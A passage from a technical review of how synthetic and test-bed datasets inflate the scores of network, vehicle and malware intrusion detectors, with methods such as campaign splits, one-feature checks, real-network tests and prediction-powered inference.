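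The method failed on the other two datasets. The published figures for UNSW-NB15 imply that about 13% of the test records were attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 87% of the time, more often than the detector trained on synthetic data. On Kitsune, the detector caught every attack but must have flagged about 94% of harmless records. Kitsune also had the best average KS, so the similarity of single features did not predict usefulness.

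The paper attributes the failures to too few features and recommends at least 30 numeric ones. However, UNSW-NB15 has 45 features in all, and comparing three datasets that differ in many ways can't establish the cause. The paper identifies its generator as CTGAN, a neural network, in the methods but as a Gaussian copula in the discussion of limitations, so it is unclear which one produced these results.

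The outcome can depend on the classifier as well. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Data*, had four language models generate Wi-Fi traffic. They gave each model the Wi-Fi standard, descriptions of the attacks, and rules about feature values that they had derived from 100,000 records of an existing dataset, AWID3. Each model produced a million records with 16 features. Classifiers trained on these and tested on AWID3 had the following F1 scores:

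| Classifier | Lowest of the four models | Highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.946 | 0.956 |
| Random forest | 0.909 | 0.930 |
| Neural network | 0.673 | 0.802 |

Boosted trees scored 0.954 and a neural network scored 0.673 using the same synthetic dataset, which Claude Opus 4.1 generated. Kampourakis and colleagues suggest that the language models reproduced the sharp thresholds that trees use but not the random variation that neural networks need. Their comparison doesn't include the same classifiers trained on AWID3, so some of the gap may be unrelated to the synthetic data. The paper calls AWID3 real traffic, but it comes from a controlled test bed.

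Their similarity scores would not have predicted these results. The average cosine similarity between original and synthetic records was about 0.98 for all four models, while KS for one feature, frame duration, ranged from 0.12 to 0.31. Cosine similarity can be high simply because one feature has large values. For example, two records that both have a channel frequency of 5,000 megahertz but have frame lengths of 100 and 600 bytes have a cosine similarity of 0.995, although one frame is six times as long as the other. The average distance between records was over 1,000, which suggests the researchers compared features without rescaling them.

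In a harder test, Kampourakis and colleagues described newly published attacks to a language model and trained boosted trees on the traffic it generated. The trees achieved an F1 score of 0.72 on recordings of those attacks. The result is preliminary, but it can't be achieved by copying an old dataset.

When synthetic data will serve as a test set, it also makes sense to run the reverse comparison, training on real data and testing on both kinds. Zarkadis and Douligeris ran the comparison in both directions, and data from three of their four generators performed almost as well as the original data in each. But the reverse test can miss a cue that exists only in the synthetic data. In the yes-or-no example, a model trained on real data would learn to ignore the feature, so its score on the synthetic data would look normal. A model trained on the synthetic data would learn the cue and then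 fail on real records, which would reveal the fault. None of these studies tested a detector under attack on both real and synthetic data, so their results concern clean accuracy. A small enough Wasserstein distance, by contrast, limits how far robustness can differ.

### Rules that real traffic obeys

Some faults are easier to find by checking the data against rules than by comparing distributions. A normal TCP connection opens with a three-step handshake, in which the client sends a SYN packet, the server replies with a SYN-ACK, and the client answers with an ACK. If someone shuffles the packets within each real connection, every test that treats packets as separate records will show a perfect match because the packets are the same, but no machines could have exchanged them in that order.

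*A Comprehensive Survey on Network Traffic Synthesis* (2025) found that over 80% of work on generating traffic does not consider whether the output follows protocol standards. In *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2025) checked the output of several generators against rules from protocol standards and earlier research. One well-known generator produced UDP packets with flags that exist only in TCP. More than half of the rules were broken by multiple samples, and generators designed for network data followed the rules no better than general-purpose ones.

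Hè and colleagues also built NetNomos, a system that enforces rules while a small language model writes the data. Before the model generates each new piece of a record, a logic solver works out which values would break a rule, and the system blocks them. The output broke no benchmark rules on three of four datasets. NetNomos learns its rules from existing data, which saves a lot of manual work but is risky when the data come from a test bed. A program trained on CIC-IDS2017, for example, could easily learn the false rule that a flood must receive a reply of about 11,595 bytes. A person or another model therefore has to separate the protocol's actual rules from patterns produced by the test bed's scripts, and NetNomos uses a language model for this.

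In *NetSSM*, Chu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared generated TCP traffic with the real recordings it was based on. When their own generator produced one connection at a time, its output had about 6% fewer correct handshakes than the recordings contained. Output from an earlier generator, NetDiffusion, had 70% fewer, but they tested it without the corrections normally applied after generation. Hè and colleagues found frequent handshake and sequence errors even with such corrections.

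Real recordings also break the rules, because a recording may start in the middle of a connection or lose packets, and equipment along the route may alter others. Chu and colleagues therefore compared rates of violations instead of requiring perfect behaviour. A dataset with no violations would have the same gap that McHugh found in the DARPA simulation.

Similar rules apply to records of activity on a computer. In *No Data?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) generate graphs that link programs, files and network connections. Their generator gives impossible links a probability of zero, such as a program starting a network connection in the way it would start another program. They also found that language models wrote plausible log entries that formed unrealistic graphs once connected, a fault that checking the entries one by one would miss.

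Checking the range of each feature is a weaker test than checking which combinations of values are valid. Raj and colleagues keep every feature between the lowest and highest values observed for its class, but note that the resulting combinations may not correspond to any valid protocol state. Data that obeys every protocol rule can also contain hidden bias. For example, the near-identical web floods in CIC-IDS2017 could pass every check of packet order and format.

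## Checking a dataset with simple models, new splits and real samples

Comparing synthetic and real records shows whether they differ, but not whether the difference affects a security score. A tester can measure that more directly by changing the model, the attack or the data and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. The easiest checks need only the existing dataset and a simple model, while the hardest need a working network or device.

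### One-feature and very small models

If one feature can separate attacks from harmless traffic, we learn little about a complex detector from its high score. In *Castles Built on Sand* (2023), D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues looked for such features in 17 datasets of network traffic and malware. For each feature, they picked a single threshold and labelled everything on one side of it an attack. The AUC of such a rule is the average of the share of attacks it catches and the share of harmless records it lets through.

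On USB-IDS-1, which has millions of flows from four denial-of-service attacks, a threshold on the initial TCP window size reached an AUC of 0.999. On the distributed floods in a corrected CIC-IDS2017, the best threshold reached 0.998. When D'hooge and colleagues pooled floods from CIC-IDS2017 and two related datasets, the best threshold reached only 0.728, which they attributed to greater variety. Pooling can also hide a cue without removing it, because a larger model can learn a separate threshold for each dataset.

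A single threshold can't isolate a narrow band, such as the flood reply sizes in CIC-IDS2017. The one-feature random forests of Flood and colleagues can, because a tree may split the same feature many times. This may be why the two checks disagree about the botnet dataset CTU-13. No single threshold beat guessing there, yet a one-feature forest identified several of the botnet classes perfectly. (The set-ups also differed, since D'hooge and colleagues pooled all the botnets and removed more features.)

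Both checks miss cues that appear only when two features are combined, such as two fields that match in every attack but rarely in harmless records. Testing every pair is still practical, since 82 features make 3,321 pairs. A high score is a reason to inspect the packets, not proof that the dataset is flawed.

### A trivial attack

If a feature looks suspicious, the tester can set it to a value typical of harmless samples in every attack and count how many attacks get past the detector. Flood and colleagues did this to show that UNSW-NB15 can't be used to rank attacks.

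Flood and colleagues also suggest a version that doesn't require knowing the harmless values. They trained a random forest on a class of web attacks in ISCX 2012, on which it performed almost perfectly. They then changed its two most important features, the bytes sent and received, by larger and larger amounts in no particular direction. The F1 score fell quickly, even though neither feature has much to do with how the attack works.

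A trivial attack tests only the cues that the tester has thought of, so a better attack may succeed where the trivial one fails. Even if the trivial attack succeeds, someone still has to check that real traffic could have the altered values.

### Removing or randomising a cue

A tester can shuffle a suspected cue among the test records to see how much the trained model relies on it, or delete the cue and retrain to see how well a model can do without it. The two tests may give very different accuracies. In the earlier example with one real feature and one artefact, the classifier is almost always right on the synthetic data. Shuffling the artefact lowers its accuracy to 50%, because the artefact then points to the wrong class half the time and outweighs the real feature. Retraining without the artefact gives an accuracy of 84.1%.

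Removing a feature may achieve little if other features carry the same information, as Fomin found with prompt detectors. It may also remove real evidence of an attack. When Roy and Minu removed addresses, ports and protocol details, their average score rose, but detection of DNS beaconing fell from 27.8% to zero. In DNS beaconing, an infected machine contacts its controller through address lookups, so the use of DNS is part of the attack and not only a trace of the test bed. Testers should therefore check the results for each attack separately before concluding that a feature was harmful.

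Randomising the cue when generating the traffic avoids this problem. Flood and colleagues varied the size of the attacked web page between 1 and 10 megabytes and the attacker's bandwidth between 1 and 50 megabits per second. The share of near-identical pairs in the most repetitive cluster of floods fell from 98% to 62%. They chose the ranges arbitrarily, and anything they did not vary stayed as uniform as before.

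### Splitting by attack campaign

Splitting by campaign instead of at random puts all of a campaign's samples in either the training set or the test set, so the test measures whether the detector recognises a new run of an attack.

In November 2026, Campos compared the two approaches on four datasets: UNSW-NB15, CIC-IDS2017, the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 by Liu and colleagues, and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Campos first reproduced earlier results on UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017, using random splits and default settings. On CIC-IDS2017, a random forest trained on 70% of the flows and tested on the other 30% separated attacks from harmless traffic with an F1 score of 0.997.

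Campos then left out one campaign at a time, trained models on the rest and tested them on the one left out. The datasets don't identify campaigns, so Campos sometimes had to treat a day of recording as a campaign. The table gives the best results from random forests and boosted trees. The last column shows results for the harder task of identifying the type of attack.

| Dataset, split by campaign | Precision | Recall | F1, attack or harmless | F1, type of attack |
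|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.801 | 0.474 | 0.596 | 0.506 |
| CIC-IDS2017, corrected | 0.989 | 0.912 | 0.949 | 0.896 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.767 | 0.288 |

On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best detector missed more than half of the attack flows. Each figure comes from the best of eight settings, so even these results slightly overstate how well the detectors perform. Training a separate detector for each attack type helped with some types. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, recall for distributed floods rose from 0.2% to 68.4%, though about half of that detector's alarms were false.

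The drop from 0.997 to 0.596 cannot be attributed only to leakage between training and test data. The first figure comes from a random forest and the second from boosted trees (the best random forest scored 0.519). Campos also limited the depth of the trees in the second set-up and discarded some harmless training flows to balance the classes. The denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 each used a different tool, and Campos merged them into one class, so leaving out a campaign often meant testing on a tool absent from the training data. This is a reasonable test of generalisation, but it is harder than recognising another run of the same tool.

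One merged class shows how large this effect could be. Campos combined port scans with infiltration, and D'hooge and colleagues counted only about 30 infiltration flows in CIC-IDS2017. With the port scans left out, the combined class had almost no training examples, and the model that classified attacks by type never recognised it. In the corrected data, the class has three campaigns instead of two and about 72,000 more flows, and the model recognised most of them. Campos also kept only successful attacks from the corrected data. Extra training examples and an easier test, as well as better labels, may therefore have contributed to the improvement from 0.596 to 0.949.

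Splitting by campaign doesn't remove a cue that every campaign shares. On UNSW-NB15, a random forest still averaged 99.3% across attacks and harmless traffic. Each of Campos's four groups contains all nine attack classes, and the same test bed produced them all, so an artefact such as time-to-live could help on every one. Campos removed one feature derived from time-to-live but does not say whether he kept the raw values.

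Cross-site scripting in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 raises a similar suspicion. The models detected it surprisingly often, although the hostile code sits in the content of web pages, which the flow records don't include. Campos suspects that the models learned the timing, length or size of the flows produced by the particular attack tool. Automated attacks outside the laboratory might well have unusual timing too, but a detector that relied on this one tool's timing would probably miss attacks from other tools.

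Roy and Minu's comparison is cleaner because they changed only the split, keeping the same boosted trees and features. Splitting the data randomly instead of by recording session raised the share of attacks detected by up to 14 percentage points.

Information can leak in other ways even when no campaign is divided. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) fits preprocessing steps, such as filling in missing values, on the training data alone, because fitting them on all the data would let the test data influence the model. It also recommends keeping hosts and sessions separate. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* recommends choosing the model and the alarm threshold without using the test period.

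### Testing on another dataset

A cue that runs through a whole dataset may disappear in one that other people made. Campos trained detectors on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on its 2018 successor, then did the reverse, using only the features and labels the two share. The F1 scores for separating attacks from harmless traffic were:

| Model | Trained on 2017, tested on 2018 | Trained on 2018, tested on 2017 |
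|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.776 | 0.459 |
| AdaBoost | 0.517 | 0.430 |
| Boosted trees | 0.381 | 0.274 |

The random forest trained on 2017 data scored slightly higher on the 2018 dataset than the best detector did (0.767) when Campos split the 2018 data by campaign. An unfamiliar dataset is therefore not always a harder test than an unfamiliar campaign. The two datasets also come from the same makers and use largely the same attack tools, so training on one and testing on the other would miss any cue they share.

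The choice of score also matters. Boosted trees trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data had an F1 of 0.813 for naming attack types, but their balanced accuracy, the average share of each class that they classified correctly, was only 0.286. Harmless traffic is so common that doing well on it hid the failures on attacks.

A different question is whether a ranking of methods carries over when researchers train each method afresh. In June 2026, Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, compared five intrusion detectors for the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's electronic control units. They used seven datasets and trained only on normal traffic. Three of the detectors work on raw messages. One learns the usual order of messages, another draws a boundary around normal traffic statistics, and the third learns which vehicle states tend to occur together. Their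 balanced accuracies on some of the data were:

| Data | Message order | Boundary | Vehicle states |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGA (Volvo V40) | 99.8% | 56.6% | 67.6% |
| ROAD (real vehicle on rollers) | 55.6% | 96.5% | 57.8% |
| CIDv2, Opel Astra | 80.0% | 82.8% | 50.0% |
| CIDv2, Renault Clio | 71.0% | 87.2% | 90.0% |

Each method came first on at least one dataset, and each did well on the data its developers had used. A researcher who tested only on DAGA would recommend the detector that came last on ROAD.

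The two CIDv2 cars make the most informative comparison because the attacks on them are the same. The detector based on vehicle states had an F1 of 30% on the Astra and 89% on the Clio, and the likely cause is a difference in the cars' normal traffic. However, most of the attacks were created by editing recordings, which may have made their timing unrealistic.

The remaining two detectors are neural networks that read decoded signals, such as speed. On SynCAN, a fully synthetic dataset, their F1 scores were 87.8% and 86.3%. On ROAD, they were 15.6% and 65.7%, and trying other settings did not close the gap. Koltai and colleagues suspect that SynCAN's few, similar signals suit the first network's design.

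The scores for all detectors that output a degree of suspicion are probably somewhat too high, because Koltai and colleagues used the threshold with the best F1, which requires knowing which messages are attacks. The datasets also differ in many ways at once, so it is rarely clear why a ranking changed. Nobody in this study tried to evade the detectors.

### Repeating the test on real systems

The most convincing check is to repeat part of the test where the model will be used. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this for detectors that watch what a program does as it runs. Researchers usually train and test these detectors in a sandbox, an isolated machine where malware can do no harm. The paper compared sandbox recordings with about a million that a security company supplied from customers' computers.

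When set to flag 1% of harmless programs by mistake, detectors of this kind catch about 95% of malware in sandbox tests, but they caught only about 17% on the customers' computers. Training on recordings from such computers raised this to 49%. The best improvements that Kaya and colleagues tried raised the detection rate from 17% to 22% without this training and from 49% to 52% with it.

Part of the gap arises because the company's other defences had already stopped the easy cases before they reached the detector. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the sandbox test for this, without changing the environment, detection fell from 95% to about 60%. Much of the rest comes from the recordings. Related malware behaves almost identically in a sandbox but varies on real machines. Some malware also stops early when it detects a sandbox, so a detector learns to associate short recordings with malware,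 a link that is absent on real computers.

A sandbox-only test could not have exposed this cue, however carefully the researchers split the data. The test on real systems had limits too, since it covered six months and one company's customers, and the malware writers were not trying to fool these detectors. The 20-qubit experiment lacked an equivalent comparison between simulator and device.

### What a small real sample can establish

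Real tests are expensive, so it helps to know how much a small one proves. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound is 5.8% after 50 failed attempts, about 1.5% after 200, and 0.3% after 1,000. If three of 200 attempts succeed, the bound is about 3.8%.

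The bound holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose the 200 attempts are ten attacks with 20 slight variations each, and a correlation of 0.5 within each group. Using the formula given earlier for related flows, they are equivalent to about 19 independent attempts, and the bound rises to roughly 15%.

The bound also applies only to the kind of attempt in the sample. A tester can learn nothing about password guessing from 200 failed floods, and little about floods by someone who has studied the detector. Even so, a bound from 200 real attempts may be more useful than a precise score from a million scripted flows, because the tester knows what kind of real attack it describes.

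### Machine labels on real inputs

Often the inputs are plentiful and only the labels are scarce. A network produces thousands of alarms, for example, but an analyst has time to check a few hundred. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a few trusted labels with many machine-made ones. Let g(x) be the machine's label for input x, and y the trusted label. With n checked inputs and N unchecked ones,

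estimate = average of g(x) over the N inputs − average of [g(x) − y] over the n inputs

The first term uses the machine's labels as if they were correct. The second measures how far off they are on average and removes that error. The 95% interval around the estimate is

± 1.96 · √( var(g − y)/n + var(g)/N )

Suppose a detector raises 10,000 alarms, and a program judges 40% of them false. Analysts check another 500 chosen at random and find 250 false (50%). The program finds 205 of the same 500 false (41%), disagreeing with the analysts on 55. Its figure is 9 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 40% + 9% = 49%, give or take 3.0 points. The analysts' labels alone give 50%, give or take 4.4 points. Matching the narrower interval with analysts' labels alone would take about 1,100 labels, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls the effective sample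 size.

The gain depends on how accurate the machine's labels are. According to *PPI++* (2023), inaccurate labels can make the original method's interval wider than the interval from trusted labels alone. The remedy is to multiply g by a weight λ in both terms. Setting λ = 0 removes the machine's labels from the estimate, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed λ leaves the estimate correct on average. As a rule of thumb from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), machine labels that explain half the variation in the true labels roughly halve the number of trusted labels required.

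Very small samples remain a problem. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* found that its formulas became unreliable below 20 trusted labels, and *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) found that every method's intervals missed the true value too often when there were few labels. If the alarms are not reasonably independent, the tester also needs a version of the method that works with groups of related alarms.

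This method is sometimes described as a way to use synthetic data, but the synthetic part is the labels. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025), for example, presents it as a way to correct the bias of synthetic labels. The basic formula assumes that the checked and unchecked inputs come from the same distribution. If the N inputs come from a script with distribution Q and the n checked ones from the target distribution P, the estimate is on average

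(true value on P) + (average of g on Q) − (average of g on P)

The last two terms cancel only if the machine gives the same average label on both. Suppose the 10,000 alarms came from a traffic generator, and the machine judged just 10% of them false. The estimate would be 10% + 9% = 19%, although the analysts found that half of the real alarms were false. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some differences between distributions, but correcting the labels cannot add a kind of traffic that the generator never produced.

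### Synthetic records for rare groups and new conditions

Synthetic test records sometimes give a better estimate of a model's accuracy than real ones, because the real ones are so few. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) argue this for tables of medical and financial records in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* If a group has only 20 real test records, a model that is right 90% of the time on that group will often score between 80% and 100% by chance. The researchers train a generator on the whole real test set, use it to produce many records for the rare group, and test the model on those.

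The generator adds no new facts, but it can apply patterns from common groups to a rare one. If these patterns hold for the rare group, the error they introduce is smaller than the chance error from a handful of records. Van Breugel and colleagues checked this against large held-out sets of real records. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the average error in estimated performance was 11.90 with synthetic records and 20.29 with the small real test set. To show how uncertain an estimate is, they train several generators and compare the results.

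The same approach can predict performance under new conditions. The researchers trained a generator and several models on US cancer records, then took a few characteristics of UK patients and had the generator fill in the rest. Accuracy estimates from this synthetic data were off by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.258 for estimates from the US test data, and they ranked the models correctly for the UK.

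The prediction depends on the assumption that the remaining features relate to the known ones in the same way in both countries. An attacker can deliberately break that kind of assumption. A generator trained on old floods might reasonably predict how a detector would handle more of them, or the same floods on a busier network, but not a new method of attack. Van Breugel and colleagues also warn that the approach may fail when a group has very few real records, and they did not test it on models under attack. The approach seems best suited to rare kinds of harmless traffic, where nobody is trying to break the generator's assumptions.

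### A worked protocol for a traffic detector

Suppose a company wants to know whether a detector catches at least 95% of web floods while raising false alarms on at most 0.1% of harmless flows. The company has a scripted dataset with twelve flood campaigns, and the detector catches 99.8% of floods in a random split. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps would suit most traffic detectors.

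1. *Fix the claim and set data aside.* The tester writes down the claim and what the attacker may change, in this case the tool, page, speed and timing. Four campaigns and a separate period of harmless traffic stay untouched. The tester chooses the model, its settings and the alarm threshold using only the other eight campaigns and the remaining harmless traffic.
2. *Try one-feature models.* Within the eight campaigns, the tester trains on some and tests on the others. Reply size alone catches 98% of the floods. The packets show that every flood requests the same page.
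3. *Run the trivial attack.* The tester sends floods that request other pages, and the full detector's detection rate drops to 40%.
4. *Vary the cue and retrain.* The tester records new campaigns with random pages, speeds, delays and packet loss, and again reserves some of them. The retrained detector catches 97% of floods in the reserved campaigns, while the best single feature catches 55%.
5. *Use another laboratory's data.* The detector catches 96% of the fast floods in a second dataset but almost none of the slow ones, which work by holding connections open. The company narrows its claim to fast floods.
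6. *Test on the real network.* The tester launches 60 fast floods at a spare server on the company's network, tuning each against a copy of the detector and varying the tool and conditions so that the attempts are close to independent. The detector catches all 60, so the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 4.9%, which supports the claim for floods of this kind.
7. *Count false alarms on real traffic.* There are 12 in 20,000 harmless flows. If the flows were independent, the upper bound would be 0.097%, just within the limit. But ten of the false alarms come from one nightly backup, so the tester needs traffic from more days and machines before accepting that part of the claim.

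If the tester adjusts the detector after step 6 or 7, those results no longer count as a final test, and the company needs new attacks and traffic to run one.

The report on the test should let someone else find a cue that the tester missed. For each class, it should include the tool, settings and machines used to produce the data, the dates it was produced, the number of separate campaigns, and the number of flows left after removing duplicates. Failed attacks need their own label. Flood and colleagues recommend including normal use of the service under attack, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognising the service. They also recommend supplying filters that locate each class in the original recordings.

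The results should include how well the detector caught each type of attack, the proportion of attacks in the test data, which features were removed and why, and how the tester chose the threshold. Raw counts of correct and incorrect decisions are also worth publishing. Koltai and colleagues left one widely cited car-network detector out of their comparison because its published table appeared to have two of these counts swapped, which made the detector look better than it was. The detector's authors confirmed the inconsistency.
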